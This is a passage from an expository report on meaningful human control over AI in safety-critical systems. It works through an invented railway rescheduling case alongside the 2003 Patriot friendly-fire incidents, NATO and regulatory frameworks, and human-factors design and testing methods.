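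In unplanned conditions such as a heatwave, a detector that the supplier trained in mild summers might give estimates that are too high across the network. This is a reason to doubt the detector, but it isn't enough reason to trust the controller, who may never have worked through a heatwave either. However, the controller can send someone to look at the points. An operator who had only the AI's own data would have a much weaker case for overruling it.

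Given the premise about fairness, the owners must either give the controller real influence over the hold or stop making the controller answer for it. If they stop, somebody else has to answer for it. The obvious candidate is whoever set the gateway's threshold, but that person's name is not on record.

The last premise is nearly a truism, but understanding alone can still improve later outcomes through other people. If a controller understood the hold but could not lift it, this train would stay held, but the controller might complain afterwards and the gateway team might then change the threshold.

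None of this shows that influence improves results. That depends on how often operators' extra information is right and how well they use it, and most of the objections concern these two factors.

### Six dimensions of control

The definition of operator influence used so far is close to one from a NATO research group on human control of military AI. In the group's working description, given by Boardman and McNeish in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, people have control if they can make informed choices early enough to influence an AI-based system, to bring about an effect they want or prevent one they don't. Military debates usually use the term "meaningful human control". People interpret it in many different ways, so *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) proposes common principles for putting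 it into practice.

An earlier NATO team, whose work Boardman and Butcher described, divided control into six dimensions, each a matter of degree. The traffic controller's scores below are rough judgements based on the invented case.

| Dimension | The traffic controller's position | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to choose among the possible actions | Can object or let the hold stand, but cannot order a shorter hold or a slow crossing | Partial |
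| Ability to change the system's behaviour | An objection releases this train but does not correct the gateway | Partial |
| Time to decide and act | 40 seconds, which is enough only because the track crew had already phoned | Partial |
| Understanding of the situation | Has a first-hand report that the points work | Good |
| Understanding of the system | Sees "unavailable", not the estimate of 0.62 behind it | Poor |
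| Ability to predict behaviour and effects | Cannot tell whether the next train will be held or whether this one will lose its driver | Poor |

Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because a high score on one dimension doesn't always make up for a low score on another. With ten minutes instead of 40 seconds, the controller could understand the estimate better by phoning the gateway team to ask about it. But neither more time nor better understanding would make up for having no way to object.

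Boardman and McNeish also turn the dimensions into sample requirements, with blanks for each project to fill in. One requires the system to give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, predict what the system will do, decide and act. Going by the earlier task analysis, that would be 75 seconds if the controller has to phone somebody, or 30 if an inspection report is already on the screen.

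NATO released the research group's report on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI* describes the report as treating control as part of a complex system of people and technology rather than as a simple attribute. The controller's scores fit that view, because the two poor ones come largely from what the gateway leaves out and what the crew system does next. A better screen for the rescheduler alone would not fix either.

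### Two sensible overrides that conflict

Boardman and McNeish warn that people may control each system and still lose control of the whole. They leave the problem to future work, but a railway example is easy to construct.

Suppose the train company's staff can also see proposed holds. At 08:14:40 the controller objects to the nine-minute hold, and the rescheduler releases the train. At the same moment, a member of the crew staff overrides the crew system and moves the train's driver to another service, so that at least one train will leave on time. Each override is sensible given what that person knows, but together they leave the train with permission to depart and no driver, and it may now block the platform for the train behind.

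Both people could influence their own system and did so in time, but neither had any sign of what the other was doing. Testing either override on its own would have revealed no problem.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Something similar may have happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot's software classifies the objects that its radar tracks. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the system fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with Patriot and similar systems, led the Army's efforts to improve its operators' vigilance after the incidents. The software followed criteria that people had programmed, so the incidents are evidence about automation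 in general rather than about learned models.

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile destroyed it and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. Several things had gone wrong by then:

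- The classification criteria covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.
- The aircraft's identification equipment did not reply to the battery's signal, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for another identification mode that all coalition aircraft used.
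- The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

The board found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in the Army report *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives the time as less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different starting points, but neither source explains the difference.

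The crew could have waited, and the board thought that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting meant risking their lives if the software was right, and the Army had trained them to fire early and trust the system. Hawley adds that operational tests had already revealed misclassification problems, but that the operators' training never included this information. On the six dimensions, the crew would score much like the traffic controller. They could choose and act, but they knew too little about the system to recognise when they should.

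US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the transponder mattered, but five of the eight contributory factors it listed concerned Patriot and how the US Army used it.

In the other incident, on 2 April, Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. By Hawley's account, after the loss of the Tornado commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so units kept their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first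 available launcher fired, and the missile's seeker found the F/A-18.

Standby gave people time to check again before firing, and automatic mode let them respond quickly to ballistic missiles. Each made sense on its own, but when the two were combined, an order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire.

Central Command explained the incident differently. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports its finding that two batteries and a command centre each mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. Their matching reports made them more confident, and the command centre then ordered the launch. If that is right, the clash between standby and automatic mode mattered less than false corroboration. People in three places could have questioned the track, but two of those places used the same type of radar and software, so their agreement was weaker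 evidence than it seemed. Hawley's explanation is more detailed, but Central Command's published summary doesn't confirm it.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance across the war. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the task force judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The task force estimated that the roughly 60 deployed Patriot units could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. At an error rate of one in a million, two million observations would produce two misclassifications.

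The task force concluded that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war. It also criticised the identification equipment and the lack of information sharing between air-defence systems. It called for more operator oversight and control, supported by changes to the software, displays and training.

Some of these weaknesses have persisted. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, though nobody died. The data network and identification system had been failing for weeks, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). In its summary, the U.S. Navy emphasises too little joint training, weak backup within the ship's crew and a lack of cohesion across the group of ships.

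### Who takes the blame?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming the nearest operator protects the technology. Elish thinks this can happen accidentally or intentionally.

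One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which remained full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps that had started automatically. Early newspaper reports mainly blamed human error, and the official commission also contrasted human failures with equipment it considered good enough.

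The operators did make the accident worse. They had the power to override the safety system but lacked the information to use that power well. The case supports Elish's point about blame, but it also shows the danger of giving people only an override.

Operators don't always get the blame. The British board looked well beyond the crew that shot down the Tornado. In the F/A-18 case, Hawley recalls that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the missile after launch. Hawley considered this unwarranted and an example of hindsight bias. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

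The idea should not excuse every operator. In the Tempe crash, which Elish uses as her opening example, an attentive operator would have had time to respond. It seems fair to assign blame by the same test suggested earlier for assigning a decisive step, which is whether the person had the information, time and authority to make the correction deliberately.

The railway's records could unintentionally create a moral crumple zone. The trace of the nine-minute hold has a column for the controller, which contains "no objection". It records the 0.60 threshold as a setting but has no column for the person who chose it. An investigator in a hurry could blame the controller, who is the only person in the trace.

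### Too slow, and sometimes wrong

The most common objection to operator influence is that people are too slow, and it is often correct. Hawley, who has spent a career on this problem, thinks people are very poor at supervising automation because they have to stay alert for hours in which nothing happens. Major General Michael Vane, who requested the Army's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack calls for a system that runs almost by itself. Boardman and McNeish add that an enemy may jam communications, or there may be too many systems for the available people to watch.

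Adding a human check can also stop a system from acting when it is needed. After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. There is often no time to get approval when a ballistic missile is on its way, so in Hawley's view the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat, though luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

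The railway is different, because a held train stays where it is. If the controller lifted the hold after three minutes, the train would still leave six minutes earlier than planned. The 40-second limit matters mainly because other systems act on the hold as soon as it is final. The crew system reassigned the driver two seconds after the limit expired. If it waited three minutes before moving a driver, the controller could have most of that time to decide. Before accepting that people are too slow, it is worth asking what sets the deadline and whether the owner of another system could relax it.

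Another objection is that people make good systems worse. The meta-analysis described earlier gives this some support, since people working with an AI that outperformed them tended to do worse than the AI alone. Suppose the rescheduler proposes 100 holds and 90 are necessary. A controller who objects to eight of the ten needless holds, but also to ten of the necessary ones, makes 88 correct decisions, two fewer than the rescheduler would make alone.

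Now suppose the controller objects only after receiving an inspection report. The controller then catches only four of the needless holds and makes one wrong objection because of a mistaken report, for a total of 93 correct decisions. These numbers are invented, but they show why the source of an objection matters. The average-performance objection is strong against operators who second-guess the AI using the same data, but much weaker against operators who have information the AI never received. Counting correct decisions also treats every mistake as equally bad, which is rarely true when safety is involved.

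### Control set in advance

When there is no time to intervene, people can still decide beforehand what the system may do. Boardman and McNeish describe limits on when, where and how a system operates, preset responses to particular situations, and conditions for aborting. Commanders can also decide not to use a system in a given place at all. The railway's owners might agree on rules like these:

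- **Limit:** the rescheduler may hold a train for at most four minutes because of an unconfirmed fault.
- **Priority:** the owners state how much worse it is to release a train towards faulty points than to hold one needlessly.
- **Abort condition:** an inspection report that the points work cancels the hold.

The abort condition would have released this train without anyone having to rush, provided the track crew had somewhere to enter its report. The four-minute limit would probably have saved the second train too, because the crew system reassigns a driver only if a hold exceeds five minutes. But if the rescheduler is allowed to renew an expired hold, it could stop a train for eight minutes with two four-minute holds, neither of which would trigger the crew system's rule. The driver would stay with the train and might miss the next service. Rules set in advance by different owners can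 conflict just as overrides can, although the owners have time to look for the conflict.

The priority matters more than it might seem, because the gateway's threshold already contains one. Let p be the probability of a fault. Holding the train is the better choice when

p × cost of a wrong release > (1 − p) × cost of a needless hold.

A threshold of 0.60 implies that a needless hold is 1.5 times as bad as a wrong release. Whoever chose it set that ratio for every controller on the network, perhaps without noticing. The ratio could be reasonable if the signalling would stop the train before it reached the faulty points, but it makes no sense if the train could derail. If a wrong release were ten times as bad as a needless hold, the threshold should be about 0.09. The track crew's call leaves a 15% chance of a fault, so the controller should then let this hold stand and send someone for a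 closer look.

Control in advance therefore answers much of the objection about speed, but the people who write the rules can't foresee everything, any more than the designers of the AI can. Patriot's classification criteria were set in advance, and the British board thought they should have been much tighter, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Boardman and McNeish accept that this approach puts a heavier burden on the people who make decisions earlier in a system's life. They want those decisions reassessed when somebody connects the system to others, and they want monitoring for unwanted emergent behaviour.

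*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a military system is deployed, so certification should come before the contract. The word "largely" seems about right, because the Army did change Patriot's procedures and training after 2003, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

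Sometimes a situation arises that nobody foresaw and that leaves no time to act. Neither a veto nor a preset rule will help then, so the only control left is deciding whether to use the system in such conditions.

### Do people want control, or the feeling of it?

An operator who can't adjust an AI system may stop using it. Research has found that people often abandon an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even when it outperforms them. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) describes three studies in which participants, who had an incentive to forecast accurately, chose between using their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result.

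This gives some unexpected support for letting operators influence AI decisions. Even if people's adjustments don't improve the decisions, the option to adjust may keep them from rejecting a system that is better than they are. This may not apply to a traffic controller, who usually can't choose to work without the rescheduler. The studies would also need repeating with trained operators under time pressure.

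It is also unclear how common the aversion is. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and point out that millions already rely on algorithms to choose films, routes and partners. Their work is not a replication of the studies on adjustable algorithms, but it suggests that over-reliance, as seen in Patriot's crews, may be as much of a problem as rejection.

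*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports that participants in its forecasting studies preferred algorithms they could adjust, even when they were allowed only very restricted changes. This should worry anyone who designs controls, because an owner could win operators' acceptance with a control that does almost nothing.

The objection about false comfort is therefore the hardest to answer. Boardman and McNeish use "nominal human control" for arrangements that include a person mainly to satisfy a policy, but one who lacks the time, understanding or ability to affect what happens. Hawley saw this in American air-defence systems. They had to operate under "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined, and officials were satisfied if somebody was at the control station. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

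A veto that exists only in name may be worse than none, because it reassures the public and gives investigators someone to blame. If the railway's owners can't give controllers the information and time to make a considered objection, they should say openly that the rescheduler decides, and name the person responsible for the threshold.

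## How do human-factors specialists design and test operator influence?

If the railway's owners decide that controllers should have real influence over holds, they have to build that influence into the system and then show that it works. Human-factors specialists start this work before anyone designs a screen and continue it for as long as the system is in use. The table shows how the usual steps apply to the railway, with suggested measures.

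| Step | Product | Measure | Railway example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the tasks | List of who does what, and why | Time each task takes, against the time available | The rescheduler proposes holds; the controller decides whether an inspection outweighs the estimate |
| Choose the display and controls | Mock-up that operators can try | Share of operators who use the right control in time | The screen shows 0.62 and has a form for inspection reports |
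| Test with planted faults | Simulator results | Needless holds released and necessary holds kept | The detector overestimates faults in hot weather |
| Train | Course and list of known weaknesses | Share of holds that controllers predict correctly | Controllers practise on recorded holds |
| Reassess when systems join | Joint test report from all the owners | Number of conflicting overrides | The rescheduler and crew system run together in a simulator |
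| Review use | Regular report with changes to make | Holds compared with later inspections | Owners learn how often controllers run out of time |

### Directing small units instead of supervising a large one

Usually the AI decides and a person supervises. Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans*, argue that this passive role is a large part of the problem. Supervisors are accountable for decisions they can't follow, and they may gradually lose the skill needed to step in. Better explanations can help, but the supervisor still only accepts or rejects what the AI proposes.

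Their alternative comes from AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. The operator would direct many small autonomous units, each simple enough to understand, instead of supervising one AI that nobody understands. The operator would set priorities and choose between strategies, while the units would carry out the subtasks. Dettling and colleagues call these units "primitives", a term from Wahde and Virgolin, who compared them to basic programming operations such as sorting.

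To find suitable units, specialists interview and observe operators to learn what they do and why. They arrange the results in a hierarchical task analysis, then rate the smallest subtasks as low, medium or high on three criteria. If a subtask falls short, they rate the task one level above it, and continue until they find units that rate high on all three.

Dettling and colleagues consider the railway task "select the best rerouting strategy" a poor candidate. They see a stronger candidate in identifying the trains affected by a disruption at a given place and time. They give brief reasons but no scores, so the ratings below are illustrative.

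| Criterion | What the raters check | Select the best rerouting strategy | Identify the trains affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear purpose | Direct link to the goal; clearly bounded subject; purpose obvious from the name | Medium: "best" could mean fewest delays or fewest cancellations | High: the list shows which trains need a decision |
| Transparent process | One type of action; inputs that people can specify | Low: mixes predicting, comparing and choosing | High: selects trains whose planned route crosses the place in that period |
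| Suitable size | Complete in itself; combines with other units without hidden side effects; manageable for the operator | Low: large enough to become a new black box | High: takes a place and a period, and returns a list |

The method doesn't resolve cases where a subtask is too fragmentary to stand alone but the task above it already mixes several actions. It is probably best to leave such a task with a person. The ratings also depend on judgement, and Dettling and colleagues don't report whether two raters would agree.

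A more serious doubt is that the method may leave the AI little useful work. Finding the affected trains takes little more than a database query. AI is most attractive for weighing many possible routes against one another, but that task fails the criteria, so the method gives it back to the controller, who has 40 seconds. By the earlier estimates, the controller needs 25 seconds to notice a hold, judge its effects and object, which leaves enough time to read three units' results at five seconds each. On a busy railway, controllers might therefore have to set most of their priorities at the start of the shift.

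The paper presents an untested method with no implementation. The project plans to evaluate actual units later for system performance and human acceptance. Acceptance alone would be weak evidence, because participants in the forecasting studies were happy with algorithms they could barely adjust.

### Do understandable units make an understandable whole?

The railway's gateway would rate high on nearly every indicator because it has one purpose, one input and a rule that fits in a sentence. Yet it did more than any other component to hide the reason for the nine-minute hold. A careful rater might mark it down for hidden side effects, but only after learning what the controller needed to know. A task analysis of the controller's work wouldn't include the gateway.

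The loop between the rescheduler and the crew system is another example, because each system's rule is easy to understand on its own. Small units still make such problems easier to diagnose. Someone who suspects a loop can confirm it by reading two short rules, whereas confirming it in an opaque planner would take many replays. Small units work best when one team chooses them all and tests them together. In a system of systems, each owner would choose its own units and might change them without telling the others. The owners could test whether controllers understand the whole system by showing them a situation, asking what will happen to the trains and the crew, and comparing their answers with a simulation.

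### What the operator sees and can change

Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, reviewed 12 articles on automation that mention oversight and found that researchers treat oversight as very similar to transparency. They argue that oversight requires more than transparency, because the operator also needs the authority and means to intervene, reverse faulty decisions and adjust the system. For the railway, this means that the controller needs both the 0.62 on the screen and the form for correcting the gateway.

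Operators can help choose the controls. In *Combining User Centered Design and System Engineering*, Amokrane-Ferka, Rousseaux and colleagues (2026) held workshops with operators and other experts from railways, power grids, business aviation and telecoms to design one AI assistant for all four industries. The team first had to agree on terms. The power company called an unexpected situation a "constraint", the railway an "incident" and the aircraft maker a "failure", so the team settled on "event".

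After the workshops, the team decided that the assistant would offer recommendations only when the operator asked, and that the operator could choose one or propose a different solution. This gives the operator more freedom than a veto. But an operator has to know there is something to ask about, so a traffic controller would still need an alert for each hold. The team had not yet evaluated the final prototype with users.

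### A control tower as a test case

Specialists can find many design problems before anyone builds the final system. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) describes a method from HAIKU, a European aviation project, and applies it to an AI assistant for air traffic controllers in an airport tower.

The assistant suggests the order in which aircraft should use a single runway. Suppose one aircraft is due to land, a second to take off and a third to land. If the third speeds up, the gap for the take-off becomes too short. The assistant then suggests landing the third aircraft before the second takes off, and the controller can ask to see the reason.

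A human-factors specialist leads the review. The other members are the owner of the design, people who do the job and have tried a mock-up or simulation, and the AI's developers. They carry out three analyses:

1. They answer about 160 questions on matters such as alerts, workload, trust and what happens when the AI fails.
2. They draw a diagram of what the person and the AI each do and work out, in time order.
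3. They look for what could go wrong at each step. In the tower case they used SHELL, a model that covers procedures, equipment, surroundings and people.

The third analysis showed that if the connection between the assistant and the display failed, the controller would not learn of changes to the sequence, so the display has to show whether the connection is working. It also showed that a controller who took over during a change of sequence would have to understand the new order at once, so the team wanted the handover checklist to include a short briefing on the assistant.

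The finding most relevant to the railway concerns unannounced flights from a flying school. These aircraft would appear on the radar, but the system would not automatically create the electronic strips that represent them in the sequence. The controller would have to add the strips by hand, so the assistant must be able to account for these additions. The track crew's phone call poses the same problem.

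Kirwan and colleagues report that the method led to design changes that the developers and users welcomed, but not whether controllers made fewer mistakes afterwards. An owner who only counts the "yes" answers to the questions could also miss problems. For example, the team answered "yes" when asked whether the display makes it clear that the AI has resolved an alert, but noted that some participants had missed the arrows that show this.

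The project has since expanded the questions. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) sets out 165 requirements in eight areas and applies them to three prototypes, two for cockpits and one for a control tower. It concludes from these early trials that design teams find the approach acceptable and that it works at different levels of AI autonomy.

### Testing with planted faults

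A review team can predict that a connection might fail, but it needs a simulator to find out whether controllers would notice. The National Academies committee describes a method by Gorman and colleagues that measures the people and the machines before, during and after a disturbance. The committee considers the method promising but wants more research to validate such methods.

In a simulation of the railway, controllers could work normally for 20 minutes before the detector began to overestimate faults. The specialists would record how many needless holds the controllers released and how many necessary ones they kept. They would keep measuring after the detector returned to normal, because controllers who had stopped trusting it might continue to release trains that should be held.

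The controllers should also have other work to do during the test, because the results would be misleadingly good if they just sat waiting for the next hold. Saghafian and colleagues cite a review of automated driving which found that people often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they can take control. If traffic controllers needed as long, they would have 13 of the 40 seconds left for tasks that take 30. Driving is a different job, so the railway would need its own figure.

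The test also needs enough controllers. If 59 controllers each face one needless hold and all object in time, the owners can be 95% confident that at least 95% of similar controllers would do the same. If the true share were only 95%, a perfect result would occur less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). If one controller fails, the owners need a total of 93 controllers for the same confidence. Each controller should also face some necessary holds, because otherwise someone who objects to every hold would pass.

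The US Department of Defense (DoD) recommends testing people and AI together during development. Its guidebook on developmental testing, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), lists human-systems integration, human-machine teaming, emergent behaviour and calibrated trust (trust that matches the system's reliability) as areas to test. The results should reach the people who design the system and those who plan its use. DoD considers such tests critical for avoiding costly rework. If the railway's owners discovered only after installation that controllers need 75 seconds, they might have to change the rescheduler, the crew system and the contracts between them.

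Specialists have no agreed standard for a sufficient test. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023) finds little or no consensus on how to test whether AI systems under human supervision fail gracefully, or on how much of the testing should be done in simulation. A simulator contains only the faults that someone thought to include, so the railway should also begin with a limited trial on a quiet line.

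### Training people to predict the system

Boardman and McNeish suggest formally requiring a training environment where staff can learn how an AI system behaves and where its limits are. They want training for everyone involved in deploying and using the system, including commanders. On the railway, this would mean training the train company's crew staff and the gateway team as well as traffic controllers, since any of them could undo another's decision.

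The specialists could test the training by showing each controller 20 recorded situations and asking which trains the rescheduler will hold. If controllers predict 11 correctly before the course and 17 afterwards, they have learned something about the system, whatever they think of the course. The specialists should repeat the test after a few months, and again after any retraining of the detector, since the controllers' knowledge may then be out of date.

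Saghafian and colleagues cite research on remote ship monitoring in which experienced operators were better at delaying unnecessary interventions and at handling emergencies with several alarms. Training should therefore include situations where controllers should leave the AI alone, because a course made up entirely of AI mistakes would teach them to object too often.

### When the system joins others

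A controller who passes every test with the rescheduler may still lose control when the owners connect it to the crew system, as in the earlier case of two conflicting overrides.

Boardman and McNeish call for this reassessment as one of many measures they consider necessary throughout a system's life. They want testing and acceptance for both the single system and the whole system of systems. Earlier measures include regulation, technical requirements and suitable training data for the AI. During use, they call for clear lines of accountability, procedures that support human control, and a way for staff to report mistakes or a loss of control. They also recommend rapid retesting when a system is refined or retrained.

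For the railway, the owners would repeat the planted faults with a traffic controller and a crew staff member working at the same time. They would count how often a released train had no driver, which testing either system alone could not show. One possible remedy is for the crew system to keep a driver reserved until the controller's time to object runs out, and to show the crew staff any objection immediately. The owners would have to test this change too, because reserving drivers could delay other trains.

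Events such as a new link, a retrained model, a changed threshold or a new message format should trigger a reassessment. In a system of systems, no single owner can order one, so the contracts would have to let any owner delay a connection or an update until the joint test is complete. Otherwise, the reassessment might happen after the trains are already running late.

Boardman and McNeish also recommend a debrief after use, which they consider most important when a system is new, has a retrained model or moves to a new setting. They doubt that reviewing single systems will be enough. The railway's reviewers should compare inspection results with both the holds that controllers objected to and those they let stand, or they will miss the needless holds that nobody questioned.

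Timing is also worth reviewing. In the invented trace, the controller opened the reason for the hold with seven seconds left, although judging and objecting take about 20. One such record might mean that the controller was distracted. If hundreds of holds show the same pattern, it is more likely that 40 seconds is too short. The owners could check for this pattern using anonymous totals, without opening individual records.

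### What the rules require

As summarised by Saghafian and colleagues, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, with measures that match each system's risks and context of use. The person overseeing a system needs to know its capabilities and limitations, detect and deal with problems, avoid over-reliance, and be able to stop or change its operation.

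Article 14 belongs to the same group of technical requirements as the logging rules in Article 12, so like them it would apply to the railway indirectly, through rail law, and only for safety components. Its duties concern one AI system at a time, so the owners could meet them for both the rescheduler and the crew system and still have conflicting overrides.

Aviation is further ahead in turning these requirements into detailed rules. On 10 November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the section of the Act that contains Article 14. A second proposal planned for 2026 would apply this general framework to each area of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA also published a draft of its latest guidance on 3 June 2026.

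In a summary for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for explanations suited to the safety and operational context. It also asks for a "clear and workable human role", which includes training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery. It states that placing a human in the loop is not enough. Authorities should ask whether the expected role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions.

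EASA's levels of AI show why that question matters. At Level 2, the AI can decide and act automatically under human oversight. At Level 3, people have little or no opportunity to intervene in real time. A rescheduler that gives controllers 40 seconds to veto a decision looks like Level 2, but if they can rarely use the veto, it is closer to Level 3 in practice. None of EASA's suggested questions for authorities covers how several AI systems affect one another, though the detailed proposals may go further than this short summary.

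British defence policy does address systems of systems. MOD's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice. Its main provisions on explanation and control include the following:

- Projects must work out how much each group of people needs to understand in order to use or develop the system responsibly.
- Projects must state where people exercise control and who is accountable, and must re-examine the form of control when the context of use changes.
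- When AI gives an operator advice, projects should identify alternative sources of information.
- Where AI interacts with other systems, people should understand its behaviour in that wider context.
- Projects must consider emergent effects between systems and failures that spread from one to another.

On the railway, the third provision would draw attention to the track crew. But a duty to consider emergent effects is modest, and the paragraphs on interacting systems don't specify a test or who would run one when the systems have different owners.

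MOD also accepts that it may be impossible to explain an individual AI decision in terms people understand. It argues that the system's performance is what matters, which makes testing critical. Relying on testing is reasonable for a single stable system but riskier for a chain of systems, because good test results for the rescheduler are weak evidence of how it will perform when connected to a retrained detector. MOD describes the policy as in many respects an "aiming point or ideal end state", since many supporting tools are still in development.

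### Workload, lost skill and late specialists

Giving operators influence also gives them more to do. Saghafian and colleagues note that automation can increase the demands on people when they have secondary tasks but must still be ready to take over, understand the situation and choose the right action. Small units could make this worse, which is why Dettling and colleagues ask raters whether the operator can realistically manage the combinations. The railway could reduce the load by asking for a decision only when the estimate is close to the threshold or conflicts with an inspection. Controllers might then miss problems with the holds they don't see, so the reviews after use would have to cover those holds.

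Loss of skill develops more slowly. In *Human factors in the age of AI*, Vatn and Myklebust (2026) cite an observational study of colonoscopy as evidence that doctors' own performance can decline after they start relying on AI. Other changes over the same period might explain part of such a decline. Railway controllers who rarely plan a timetable themselves could become worse at judging the rescheduler's plans, even though they keep the right to object. Dettling and colleagues expect an active role to help people build skill, but have not yet tested this. Meanwhile, controllers could regularly plan the response to a simulated disruption without the AI, and the specialists could track whether their plans get worse from year to year.

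Human-factors specialists often join a project too late to change how tasks are divided. Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues observe that traditional systems engineering tends to focus less on a system's users than on clients and authorities. Software teams that release frequent "good enough" versions can also overlook problems in how people and algorithms interact, according to *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications*. Technical standards do little to correct this. Vatn and Myklebust describe a gap in the standards for human factors in AI, and note that even the next edition of IEC 61508, a major standard for safety-related systems, covers the subject in a limited and largely implicit way.

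Early involvement need not take long. Kirwan and colleagues estimate that each of their three analyses takes one to five days plus some preparation, so all three would take three to 15 days plus preparation. But Vatn and Myklebust argue that user testing has no clear end point for systems that learn from data, so specialists and users have to stay involved throughout the system's life. If the supplier retrained the detector every month and the owners repeated all three analyses each time, the analyses would take 36 to 180 days a year.

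The owners could repeat only the parts that an update affects, but they would have to know which updates matter to operators. A change in one estimate from 0.62 to 0.59 looks trivial to the supplier, but it determines whether a train leaves. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* calls for new tests with people after "meaningful software changes", and adds that researchers still have to define "meaningful".
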